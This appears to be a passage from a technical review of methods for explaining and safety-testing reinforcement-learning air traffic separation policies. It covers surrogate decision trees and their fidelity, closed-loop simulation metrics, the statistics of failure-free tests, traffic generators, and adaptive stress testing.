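To train the tree, Guo and colleagues run the original model in BlueSky and store pairs of situations and chosen actions. Training then adjusts all the branches and leaves together to make the tree's answers match. In the method's original form, the quantity to minimise for one example is

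$$L = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(s) \sum_c T_c \log Q^{\ell}_c$$

where $P^{\ell}(s)$ is the path probability of leaf ℓ and $T_c$ is the target probability of action *c*. (Frosst and Hinton's printed formula has an extra logarithm, which would apply to a negative number. The version here follows their description in words.) A second term penalises branches that send nearly everything one way, because such branches tended to get stuck in training.

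Frosst and Hinton found that a tree can learn better when its training targets include a neural network's predictions. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the correct labels alone and 96.76% when the predictions were added. The network itself reached 99.21%. SESAME's trees learn only which action D2MAV chose, although D2MAV also outputs a probability for each action. Training on those probabilities would let a tree distinguish a near tie from a clear choice, and would be easy to try.

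### What the controller sees

SESAME displays the tree's answer in two ways. The tree plot shows every branch as a grid of squares, with a column for each type of input. The squares are coloured as in the saliency map, but here the colours represent the branch's weights. Thick arrows mark the path to the answer. The trajectory plot, meant for quick reading, shows the aircraft on their routes and highlights the input with the largest weight at each branch on the path. A text box gives the advice and the reason for it.

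In the worked example, a tree of depth 3 copies D2MAV-NC, and the ownship is near an intersection, surrounded by five intruders. The top branch gives most weight to the ownship's distance from the end of its route. The next branch gives most weight to the third intruder's distance from the end of its own route, and the last branch to the distance between the ownship and the closest intruder. The path ends at "decelerate", and Guo and colleagues explain that the aircraft slows to avoid a possible collision at the intersection.

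They also say that the top branch makes sense because the aircraft's ultimate goal is to reach its destination. That is doubtful, since D2MAV's reward includes nothing for arriving. On a fixed route, the distance to the end also gives the aircraft's position, so the tree may be using it as a proxy for distance to the intersection. The three highlights include neither of the two inputs that measure that distance directly, so a controller would have to take the stated reason on trust.

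The rule for choosing highlights has a more serious flaw. Weights don't change after training, so a branch highlights the same input every time a decision passes through it. A tree of depth 3 has four possible routes through its branches, so it can produce at most four different sets of highlights, whatever the traffic. In this example, every set would include the ownship's distance from the end of its route. Multiplying each weight by the current value of its input would be better, because it would show which input contributed most to the sum in this situation.

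Highlighting only one term per branch also omits most of the roughly 40 terms in the sum, and many small terms together can outweigh the largest. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) avoids this problem in trees that copy a game-theory solver by limiting each branch to five of the 156 available inputs and displaying all five. The restricted tree matches the solver less closely, which is a deliberate tradeoff.

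Another option is to turn the tree into prose. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) builds a decision tree that copies an agent, extracts a description of the agent's behaviour from the tree, and uses a language model to explain it. A controller may find text easier to read, but the language model adds another step at which the explanation can depart from the original decision.

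### How often the tree matches the model

Fidelity is the share of situations in which the tree picks the same action as the original:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\,Y_{\text{tree}}(s) = Y_{\text{model}}(s)\,\big]$$

*S* is the set of test situations, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues measured fidelity in two simulated airspaces, A and B, each with several intersections and aircraft entering at random. They trained trees of depth 1 to 6 on both models and tested them on situations from 100 simulated runs. They also trained hard trees for comparison.

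Guo and colleagues fixed the number of intruders for D2MAV-A to make the two models comparable. A soft tree needs a fixed number of inputs, so the results don't show how it would perform if the number of intruders changed.

Fidelity in per cent, by depth of tree:

| Airspace and model | Tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D2MAV-A | Soft | 66.71 | 73.74 | 72.59 | 71.22 | 72.34 | 72.00 |
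| | Soft, normalised | 68.49 | 76.34 | 78.55 | 78.35 | 76.71 | 78.17 |
| | Hard | 69.34 | 67.67 | 74.33 | 75.53 | 73.05 | 76.42 |
| A, D2MAV-NC | Soft | 67.77 | 87.50 | 89.47 | 90.91 | 90.96 | 92.00 |
| | Soft, normalised | 46.61 | 87.76 | 90.75 | 94.15 | 95.10 | 95.80 |
| | Hard | 42.87 | 72.64 | 76.58 | 82.55 | 85.81 | 85.83 |
| B, D2MAV-A | Soft | 58.26 | 71.71 | 74.42 | 76.73 | 77.72 | 78.86 |
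| | Soft, normalised | 57.50 | 71.64 | 78.96 | 82.63 | 84.66 | 88.18 |
| | Hard | 44.69 | 48.43 | 59.30 | 68.63 | 71.15 | 71.30 |
| B, D2MAV-NC | Soft | 88.92 | 91.72 | 92.99 | 93.37 | 93.53 | 94.01 |
| | Soft, normalised | 88.93 | 91.72 | 94.72 | 96.07 | 97.26 | 97.67 |
| | Hard | 71.44 | 88.96 | 88.96 | 90.70 | 90.50 | 91.66 |

"Normalised" trees have a batch normalisation layer in front, which subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation so that speeds and distances are on the same scale. Normalisation raised fidelity in every comparison from depth 3 upwards, by more than 9 percentage points for D2MAV-A in airspace B at depth 6. In shallower trees it made little difference to fidelity or lowered it. The largest drop was from 67.77% to 46.61%, for D2MAV-NC in airspace A at depth 1.

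The soft trees' advantage over hard trees is uneven. For D2MAV-A in airspace A, hard trees beat the plain soft trees at five of the six depths, and the best normalised soft tree leads the best hard tree by only 2 points. For the same model in airspace B, that lead is 17 points.

D2MAV-A is harder to copy than D2MAV-NC in both airspaces. This may be because its attention mechanism adjusts how much each intruder matters as the traffic changes, while the weights in a tree's branches stay fixed. Fidelity for D2MAV-A peaked at a tree depth of 3 in airspace A but was still rising at depth 6 in airspace B.

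Better inputs might help more than extra depth. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) copied the policies of small teams of simulated drones into hard trees. Fidelity rose from 78.2% with the drones' raw observations to 97.9% with added purpose-built inputs, such as distances to neighbours and summaries of the drones' messages. For D2MAV-A, one could add the difference between two aircraft's arrival times at a crossing, which a weighted sum can't compute because it requires dividing distance by speed.

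### One mismatch a minute

Each aircraft receives a decision every 12 seconds, or five a minute. A tree with 95.80% fidelity differs from the model on 4.2% of these decisions, or about once every five minutes per aircraft. A tree with 78.55% fidelity differs about once a minute. The worked example used a tree of depth 3, which is easier to read than one of depth 6, but its fidelity is only 90.75%, so it differs from the model about once every two minutes.

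These are averages, and the even spacing assumes that errors are independent. Traffic changes little in 12 seconds, so a tree that makes an error at one step may well make another at the next. The explanations for an aircraft could be correct for ten minutes and then wrong several times in a row during one difficult encounter.

A controller is also responsible for many aircraft. In the airspace B example with 27 aircraft, even the best tree for D2MAV-A, with 88.18% fidelity, would disagree with the model on approximately three of them at any moment, on average.

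In each of these cases, the explanation describes a decision that the model didn't make. Suppose D2MAV-A advises an aircraft to hold its speed, but the tree's path ends at "decelerate". Showing the tree's action on the screen would contradict the advice. If the screen instead shows the model's advice beside the tree's path, the controller reads reasons for slowing down as reasons for holding speed, and nothing on the screen reveals the error. The dissertation *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance* presents SESAME as a way to improve users' trust. Fidelity doesn't measure trust, and more trust would be harmful whenever the explanation is wrong.

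### What a fidelity score can hide

Guo and colleagues compare their trees with a random policy, which scores 33.33% because there are three actions. A fairer comparison would be a tree with no branches, which always gives the most common action. They don't report how common each action was, but the table allows a rough estimate.

In airspace B, a tree of depth 1 matches D2MAV-NC 88.93% of the time. The tree has two leaves, so it can give at most two of the three actions. Those two must make up at least 88.93% of the model's decisions, and the more common one at least 44%. One action may well dominate, but it probably makes up less than 89% of decisions. A hard tree with one branch scored only 71.44%, and such a tree should do at least as well as always giving the most common action overall, because it normally gives the most common action on each side of the branch.

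By the same reasoning, D2MAV-NC gives its most common advice at most about 43% of the time in airspace A, so 95.80% is a strong result there. For D2MAV-A in the same airspace, the figure could be as high as 69%. If so, the best tree would correct only about 30% of the errors made by always giving the most common advice.

An average can also hide errors in rare, dangerous situations. If one decision in fifty involves an intruder within 5 miles, a tree could be wrong about all of them and still score 98%. Guo and colleagues report only the overall figure. Separate scores for intruders under 3 miles, from 3 to 10 miles and beyond 10 miles would match the steps in D2MAV's reward and show whether the tree fails when intruders are close. Some errors are also worse than others. If the model decelerates, a tree that predicts acceleration is further off than one that predicts holding speed.

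Farooq and Iqbal checked where their trees disagreed with the model. Only 7% of the disagreements came when a drone was within two grid squares of another, and 68% came in crowded areas. How reassuring the 7% is depends on how often drones were that close. The trees would have disagreed with the model in about 1.5% of close encounters if these made up 10% of all situations, but in about 15% if they made up only 1%.

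Matching actions don't guarantee matching reasons either. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) copies a neural network that controls a simulated power grid into a hard tree. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. Scrambling the inputs showed that the network depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mostly on how the grid's elements were connected. An operator who read the tree would learn a workable rule for running the grid, but not the rule the network uses.

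SESAME's offline half offers a way to test for this problem, because it scores the original model's inputs directly. If the inputs the tree highlights also get high saliency scores for the same decision, the explanation is more credible. Guo and colleagues don't make this comparison. Their tree example comes from D2MAV-NC in airspace A, and their saliency examples come from D2MAV-A in airspace B.

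### Hiding explanations that don't match

The simplest remedy is to show the tree's explanation only when the tree picks the same action as the model. The software already has both actions, so comparing them takes almost no extra computation, and this removes every explanation of a decision that the model didn't make.

However, at 78.55% fidelity, more than a fifth of the advice would come without an explanation. These gaps would probably occur in unusual traffic, when controllers most need an explanation. The filter also can't detect when the tree chooses the same action as the model for a different reason. Showing no explanation would still be more useful than showing a false one, provided that controllers know what its absence means.

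### Giving dangerous errors more weight

Training can also concentrate on the decisions that matter most. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) developed a method for this, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It gives each situation a weight equal to the difference between the reward the original policy expects and the reward it would expect after taking the worst available action first:

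$$\text{weight}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

VIPER weights each training situation by the difference between the model's estimated values for the best and worst actions. If two aircraft are converging and accelerating would cause a loss of separation, the difference is large, so this situation appears more often in the tree's training data. If every action is safe, the weight is close to zero. VIPER also collects training situations while the tree controls the system, so the tree learns to recover from its own mistakes.

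Bastani and colleagues prove that plain fidelity can rank two copies in the wrong order. In their example, a copy that differs from the original in a tiny share of steps loses all the reward, while one that differs in a large share still earns almost all of it. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the approach to several agents acting together, which is closer to air traffic.

VIPER's weights need adapting for D2MAV, which estimates the future reward of a situation but not of each action in it. For such models, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, so it can be high when the choice of action doesn't matter or low when two aircraft are about to come too close. The designers could instead simulate each action from the stored situation and record the smallest separation that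 follows.

A cruder method is to choose the training data by hand. Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only situations in which at least one power line was above 85% of its limit. For air traffic, one could keep only decisions made when an intruder was within 10 miles. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used equal numbers of examples of each action to train trees for CartPole, a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole. This keeps a common action from dominating the training data, but rare actions aren't necessarily dangerous.

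### Flying the tree itself

If the tree issued the instructions, its path would be the actual basis of every decision, and it would need to control the traffic well, whether or not it matched the original model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) took this view of a balancing task. It judged a tree of depth 7 mainly on whether it could keep its balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, though it also recorded how closely the tree matched the original.

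A tree can do better than the model it copies. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's simulations, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. They suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same situation. The tree still had unsafe moments, even in an episode it completed, when it briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit.

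*VESPA*, by König, Marton and colleagues (2026), tested six tree controllers on CartPole, three of which came from VIPER. All six had nearly perfect average scores, but the paper could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One VIPER tree failed from 12 of 100 million random starting positions, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss the failure.

König and colleagues then retrained trees from situations that led to failures. Before retraining, no tree provably succeeded from every starting position in a task where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. After retraining, 53 of 60 runs produced one that did. On CartPole, the average number of provably safe steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still short of 200, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. CartPole has four inputs and one agent, whereas the D2MAV trees have about 40 inputs and every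 aircraft's action changes the traffic around the others.

A tree that controls well may also be too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 branches per drone, and they propose extracting parts of 8 to 15 nodes for people to inspect. They also used the trees as stand-ins for the networks in safety calculations. Their worst-case formula takes the tree's own risk of collision and adds, for every step, the rate at which the tree and the network disagree. With 2.1% disagreement at each of 200 steps, the upper limit on the collision probability is about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. They therefore simulated the networks directly for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%, close to the 0.3% they had calculated for the trees.

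Guo and colleagues report no simulations in which their trees control the aircraft. The software already exists, so it would be simple to replace D2MAV-NC with its best tree in the same two airspaces and count the losses of separation. If the tree did as well, there would be little reason to keep the network.

### Explaining what is forbidden

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), uses trees to explain a safety check and leaves the learned policy as it is. The check, called a shield, blocks any action whose risk exceeds a set limit. The shield is a large table listing the permitted actions in every situation, so a tree can reproduce it exactly.

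The explanation has three levels. The top tree classifies the situation as safe, critical (some actions are too risky), dangerous (all actions are) or unsafe (a violation has already happened). A smaller tree then shows which actions the shield permits. If the user asks why it blocked a particular action, a diagram shows how that action could lead to a violation even if the safest possible actions followed.

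Rieder and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that must stay near the centreline while taxiing. A shield with 1,105 entries became a top tree of 21 nodes and lower trees of 6 nodes on average. For a car on a three-lane motorway, a shield with 232,216 entries became a top tree of 57 nodes and lower trees of 45 nodes on average. The researchers judged how understandable the trees were by their size and had not yet tested them on users.

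For an air traffic controller, "accelerating is forbidden because the aircraft ahead is too close" may be more useful than a list of weights. But the method doesn't explain why the policy chose one permitted action over another, and in a safe situation it explains nothing. It also needs a finite list of situations and a model of how each action changes them. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) likewise builds trees that match a control policy on every available data point. A crowded sector has too many combinations of positions and speeds to list, so designers would have to simplify it, for instance by treating aircraft in pairs.

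Some air traffic researchers build the controller from readable rules, so it doesn't need a surrogate. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) outlines such a system, called Agent Mallard. Agent Mallard keeps aircraft on predefined GPS-guided routes, so it only has to choose between lanes and levels, and it resolves conflicts using a simulation that includes uncertainty.

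## Measuring behaviour over many simulated flights

A policy can handle traffic badly even when each of its decisions looks sensible on its own. Researchers test for this with closed-loop simulation, in which the policy keeps reacting to traffic changed by its earlier instructions until the aircraft leave. An open-loop test stops early, for example when the first avoidance manoeuvre ends.

*Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) compared short runs with complete flights, using avoidance programs that follow fixed logic and don't learn. Four aircraft crossed an area about 20 kilometres wide, in 122,416 arrangements of starting points and destinations. The frequency of manoeuvres in the short runs explained 73% of the variation in extra fuel over complete flights, and the average angle of the turns explained 77%.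 The same measures explained only 11% of the variation in losses of separation. These percentages are rough because they are based on just seven versions of the programs, but they suggest that a short test can predict extra fuel use much better than losses of separation.

### What to count

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | Breaches of the required distance | A brief, shallow breach counts the same as a near collision |
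| Near mid-air collisions | Much closer approaches | They are so rare that a short test may show none |
| Minimum distance | The closest approach in each run | A good average can hide one dangerous run |
| Number of instructions | Changes of speed, heading or level | A low number can mean good planning or failure to act |
| Extra fuel, energy or time | The cost compared with an undisturbed flight | A policy can save fuel by letting aircraft pass closer together |

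The NASA framework for small drones combines several of these. Yarramreddy and colleagues trained their program on 150 encounters between two drones, running through the full set 50 times and testing it on the same 100 separate encounters after each pass. Each drone started 4,000 metres from the point where the routes crossed, a 200-second flight at 20 metres per second.

Yarramreddy and colleagues recorded the share of conflicts resolved, the closest distance between the drones while they were in conflict, the time left before the predicted collision, and the energy used. The share of resolved conflicts and the closest distance both rose during training, and the program resolved conflicts well before the 60-second limit. Energy use stayed roughly constant. All the curves were still fluctuating after 50 passes, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

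In one flight from the last pass, the drone turned 35 degrees left, 57 degrees right and 22 degrees left, which put it back on its original heading. The other drone never reacted, and there was no third drone. The test therefore measures how well the program handles an isolated encounter, the easiest case.

### The domino effect

In heavier traffic, avoiding one conflict can create another, which researchers call the domino effect. For example, the policy might turn aircraft A right to avoid B, sending A towards C, which was no threat while A flew straight. Turning C away may then bring it towards D.

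An explanation of a single decision can be correct and still miss a conflict that the decision causes later. If the policy turns aircraft A to avoid B, a saliency map for that turn would correctly show B as the main influence. The conflict with aircraft C doesn't exist yet, and C may not even be among the policy's inputs. A later map, for C's turn, would show A as the influence, but not that the policy's earlier decision had put A on a path into conflict with C.

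To measure the effect, an analyst can run the same traffic with and without avoidance and compare the number of conflicts:

$$D = \frac{N_{\text{with}}}{N_{\text{without}}} - 1$$

A value of 0.5 means that avoidance produced half as many conflicts again as flying straight on.

Some chains of manoeuvres go on for a very long time. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues stopped any flight that had not arrived after 1,000 seconds. With DAIDALUS, one of the two programs, flights timed out in 1.6% of arrangements because each aircraft planned its own return to its route and they kept getting in one another's way. Giving the aircraft a fixed order of priority ended these timeouts and cut the extra fuel from 9.71% to 4.83%.

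Its effect on safety depended on the distance used to measure it. The share of arrangements in which two aircraft came within 4,000 feet (about 1,200 metres) rose from 1.4% to 2.4%. The number in which they came within 2,000 feet fell from about eight to five, but that change is too small to mean much.

The problem grows when all the aircraft are avoiding each other. *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, notes that intruders avoiding each other become harder to predict, which makes the ownship's manoeuvres less effective. Agent Mallard, Kent and colleagues' rule-based system mentioned above, guards against domino effects by planning ahead. It resolves the earliest predicted conflict, simulates the whole sector again, and only then moves on to the next. D2MAV has no such step, so it can avoid domino effects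 only if it learned to in training.

### Reading a policy from its actions

In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) studied both the domino effect and the behaviour behind it. Their simulated drones fly over a city in layers, and all traffic in a layer heads in roughly the same direction. At any time, about 5% of the drones are climbing or descending to another layer. Only these drones avoid others, and the policy gives each an action every 1.5 seconds. Drones must stay at least 50 metres apart laterally or 25 feet (7.62 metres) apart vertically.

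The traffic is very dense, at 55 drones per square kilometre. The paper gives the density as 55 per square nautical mile and 188 per square kilometre, but these figures agree only if the units are swapped. The reward is +1 for reaching the target layer, −1 for a loss of separation and 0 otherwise.

Groot and colleagues trained four versions of the policy. One controlled only vertical speed, another vertical and horizontal speed, a third horizontal speed and heading, and the last all three. They then drew heat maps in which the colour shows the average action, one axis shows the time until the closest approach to the most urgent neighbour, and the other shows the predicted distance at that moment. For turns and changes of horizontal speed, they averaged the sizes and ignored the direction, since left and right turns would otherwise cancel out. Hamm also lists action heat maps among her explanation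 methods.

The version that controlled only vertical speed changed its behaviour abruptly at a predicted distance of 50 metres, where a conflict begins. Vertical speed can't change how far apart two drones pass horizontally, so this version could do nothing useful about that distance in advance. The other three versions had no sharp boundary and acted even when the predicted distance was above 50 metres. The one that controlled both speeds kept a steady vertical speed and reduced it only when the closest approach was imminent.

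Groot and colleagues interpret the early actions as conflict prevention, in which small adjustments leave more room for later manoeuvres. They compared each version with the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a formula that finds the shortest way out of a conflict and acts only after a conflict arises. Every method caused more conflicts than flying straight on, but the two learned versions that controlled horizontal speed and one other variable caused fewer conflicts than MVP with the same controls.

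The version with horizontal speed and heading also had fewer losses of separation than MVP, even though it was worse at resolving conflicts. With the learned policy, 0.33% of conflicts became losses of separation, compared with 0.15% for MVP, so it must have had less than about half as many conflicts. A test that presented both methods with ready-made conflicts would have wrongly ranked MVP above the learned policy.

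The heat maps alone are weaker evidence of prevention, because aimless movement could look like early action. The reward includes no penalty for manoeuvring, and the training algorithm, soft actor-critic, gives a bonus for varied actions. Averaging the sizes of random left and right turns also produces a positive number. The lower number of conflicts makes prevention more plausible. A direct test would be to block all actions above 50 metres, rerun the same traffic and see whether conflicts increase.

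Whether losses of separation are counted per hour or per flight also matters here. The versions with only vertical speed control and with all three controls climbed and descended slowly. Groot and colleagues found that this reduced losses of separation per unit of time but not per manoeuvre, because each manoeuvre took longer. An hourly rate would make these policies look safer to a regulator, although a drone would be no more likely to reach its layer safely.

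### Noisy positions and mixed fleets

In their 2023 work on air taxis, Brittain and colleagues varied both the test conditions and the policy. The simulated aircraft followed New York's helicopter routes between 29 landing sites, in five lanes 300 feet apart vertically. They set demand at 5% of the city's taxi trips. The new policy, SACD-A, chose a speed or level action every four seconds. The test covered 100 randomly chosen three-hour windows. A near mid-air collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet laterally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

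The main measure was the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the policy})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

In a fleet of 100, the policy removed about 19 out of 20 near mid-air collisions (a ratio of 0.05) when at least 95% of the aircraft used SACD-A. This comparison favours the policy, because without it the simulated aircraft fly their planned routes and ignore each other. Real operations would have controllers, pilots or another safety system, and the policy would have to improve on those.

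Brittain and colleagues also added random errors to the positions that the policy received, with standard deviations of 0.0001 degrees in latitude and longitude (about 11 metres north to south) and 100 feet in altitude. A 100-foot error is as large as the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. Even with these errors, SACD-A had a lower risk ratio than D2MAV-A with perfect positions. SACD-A had trained on 2.36 billion steps and D2MAV-A on 256 million, which may explain part of the difference.

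Position errors may be manageable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trained one drone policy with position errors and one without. When tested with errors, both had fewer losses of separation than MVP, with little difference between them. However, the errors in both studies follow a normal distribution, so the results may not apply to a faulty receiver that puts an aircraft 300 metres off for ten minutes.

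Aircraft without a separation policy were a bigger difficulty. When 75% or fewer of the aircraft had a policy and the rest followed their flight plans, the older D2MAV-A was safer than SACD-A, possibly because SACD-A relies more on neighbouring aircraft to cooperate. Any real introduction would start with few equipped aircraft, so the policy that performs best when every aircraft uses it could be the wrong one to introduce first.

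Two 2026 studies tested traffic in which drones follow different policies. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* gave two drone fleets seven combinations of policies and aircraft configurations, and evaluated the learned policies over 300 simulated runs. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* had language models control drones in BlueSky and counted near mid-air collisions separately for pairs of language models and for pairs in which the other drone followed fixed rules. Training on decisions labelled by people reduced both counts. Another method, which trained the model on preferences between answers, helped in some settings but was less robust in mixed traffic, a difference that a single total would have hidden.

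### Joining small turns into larger instructions

Controllers give instructions by voice on a shared radio frequency, so a policy that constantly corrects every aircraft would be unusable even if it kept them apart. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in Project Bluebird's simulator. The policy controls two airliners in an artificial sector for 30 minutes. Every six seconds, it turns one of them 10 degrees left or right, or does nothing.

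A policy trained only to follow the routes gave an average of 113.0 instructions per run. Carvell and colleagues then trained another with a penalty for giving an instruction within a minute of the last. The average fell to 14.5, and the remaining instructions came in bursts, because the penalty is smallest when instructions follow each other without a gap.

Action stacking combines each burst of turns into one instruction. The software holds the traffic still, updates the aircraft's assigned heading and runs the policy again. It adds up identical turns until the policy chooses to do nothing or to turn the other aircraft. For example, seven 10-degree right turns become "turn right 70 degrees". Stacking cut the average to 7.2 instructions without retraining.

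Carvell and colleagues also trained a policy to keep the two airliners 5 nautical miles apart, and compared it with one that could choose any turn of up to 90 degrees directly, in steps of 10 degrees. Each policy flew 100 runs:

| Policy | Runs with a loss of separation | Average instructions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Small turns, stacked | 1 | 81.2 |
| Large turns, chosen directly | 9 | 126.3 |

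If the two policies were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the difference between these two trained networks is probably real. This doesn't show that stacking made the first one safer, because the networks trained with different sets of actions and retraining them might change the result. Running the same network with and without stacking on the same traffic would isolate the effect of stacking. Stacking might increase the risk, since it commits an aircraft to a large turn at once.

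The model also issues far too many instructions to be practical. It averages 81.2 in 30 minutes for only two aircraft, which is one every 22 seconds, or about 40 per aircraft. In the training reward, fewer than 30 per aircraft counted as success. The paper's example flight, with seven instructions and a minimum separation of 18 nautical miles, went much better than the average run.

### What a clean record can prove

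Even a test without any failures leaves some risk open. Suppose failures are independent and occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 hours without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.01 per hour, or one every 100 hours. The air taxi test of 100 three-hour windows also covered 300 hours, so even if no near mid-air collisions had occurred, it could not have shown that the rate for the whole network was below 0.01 per hour. The same formula works for runs. D2MAV-A had no losses of separation in 200 runs in each of two sectors, so its failure rate in each sector could still be as high as 1.5% of runs.

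Counting flight hours gives a larger *n*. If 100 air taxis were in the air throughout, 300 hours would become 30,000 flight hours, and the limit would fall to 0.0001 per flight hour. But the formula assumes that failures are independent, and aircraft in the same traffic affect each other. Brittain and colleagues also describe the windows as coming from "a given day". If they mean a single day, the 300 hours repeat the same 24 hours of demand many times.

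Aviation's targets are much stricter. MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026), from the agency that monitors height-keeping in the Middle East, gives the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) targets for airspace where airliners cruise 1,000 feet apart vertically. The limit is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from all causes, or one in 200 million flight hours. Technical height-keeping errors may account for at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ of that. Showing by testing alone that the overall limit is met would take 600 million flight hours without a fatal accident.

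Most losses of separation don't end in a fatal accident, so these targets don't apply to them directly. An analyst can multiply the rate of losses of separation by the probability that one becomes a collision, then compare the result with the targets. If that probability were one in 10,000, for example, a policy would need fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁵ losses of separation per flight hour, and 60,000 flight hours without one would be enough to show it. A simulator could run that many hours, but the analyst would still need separate evidence for the one-in-10,000 probability.

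MIDRMA also uses a model, which combines traffic samples with data on height-keeping and reports of aircraft that strayed from their assigned level. Its estimate for 2025 was 9.278 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per flight hour, less than a fifth of the limit. About 90% of that estimate comes from operational causes such as errors by controllers and pilots, and MIDRMA warns that incomplete reports from several states reduce confidence in this part.

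Searching for failures, the subject of the next section, can find them with far fewer runs, but it doesn't directly show how often they would occur in ordinary traffic.

### Dependence on the traffic generator

Simulating more hours reduces statistical uncertainty only about how the separation model behaves in the traffic that the simulator produces. *Inferring Traffic Models in Terminal Airspace from Flight Tracks and Procedures* (Jung and Kochenderfer, 2023) presents two traffic generators built from radar records of arrivals at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport. One generates each flight independently, while the other also models how pairs of successive arrivals move relative to each other.

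Each generator produced 1,000 groups of three aircraft arriving at the same runway. Jung and Kochenderfer counted 781 losses of separation when the flights were generated independently and 482 with the pairwise model. No separation policy was involved, so the whole difference comes from the generators. Jung and Kochenderfer counted every distance under 3 miles as a loss, although some of those aircraft may have had enough vertical separation.

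The difference would also affect a policy's test results. If a policy left 24 losses of separation in each set, its risk ratio would be 0.03 with independent flights and 0.05 with the pairwise model. If it instead prevented 95% of the original losses in each set, about 39 would remain with independent flights and 24 with the pairwise model.

The choice between the two generators isn't obvious, because the pairwise model matched the real distribution of speeds better, while the independent one was slightly closer on distances between aircraft. Both put aircraft close together much more often than the real traffic did, and both produced many flights below 100 knots, a speed that most airliners can't maintain. A policy tested on such traffic might fail in situations that could never arise, or spend so much of the test in them that testers learn little about how it handles ordinary arrivals.

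The simulator's model of aircraft movement also affects the results. Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025), in *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, trained policies in a simple simulator and then in a more detailed one. With soft actor-critic, spending 60% of the training in the simple simulator raised the final reward in the detailed one by 24%. Two of the five algorithms gained little or did worse, possibly because they adapted less well to the change of simulator.

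Most studies test a policy on the kind of traffic it trained on. Carvell and colleagues, for example, generated their training and test flights with the same random process. Testing on a second generator would be more demanding if its traffic differed from the first's. When Jung and Kochenderfer gave their Kennedy model the arrival routes for Charlotte, North Carolina, the resulting traffic still looked more like Kennedy's than Charlotte's.

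## Searching for failures and proving their absence

Nothing goes wrong in most randomly simulated flights. Testers can instead search for failures deliberately, or try to prove that a policy can't fail anywhere in a defined set of situations.

### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a second learner controls the disturbances, which are the things the simulator would normally choose at random, such as a pilot's turns, the wind or a sensor's errors. The learner earns a reward for making the tested system fail, and a higher reward if the disturbances that led to the failure were likely.

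Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain why likelihood matters. A determined opponent can nearly always cause a collision, for example by swerving into another vehicle at the last moment, and such cases teach engineers little. Their reward is

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

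Here *x* is the disturbance, *p*(*x* | *s*) is its probability in situation *s*, *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft, and $R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The penalty −*d* guides the learner before it has found any failure, because the penalty is smaller when the aircraft pass closer together. The logarithms of the probabilities sum to the logarithm of their product, so the failure with the highest total is also the most likely.

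Take three short runs, with a bonus of 100 and distances in feet:

| Run | Probabilities of the disturbances | Sum of logarithms | Ending | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder slows gently three times | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −4.8 | Failure | 95.2 |
| The intruder flies normally twice, then dives | 0.7, 0.7, 0.0001 | −9.9 | Failure | 90.1 |
| The intruder flies normally throughout | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −1.1 | Miss by 2,000 feet | −2,001.1 |

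The gentle slowing wins. Its probability is 0.008, about 160 times that of the dive.
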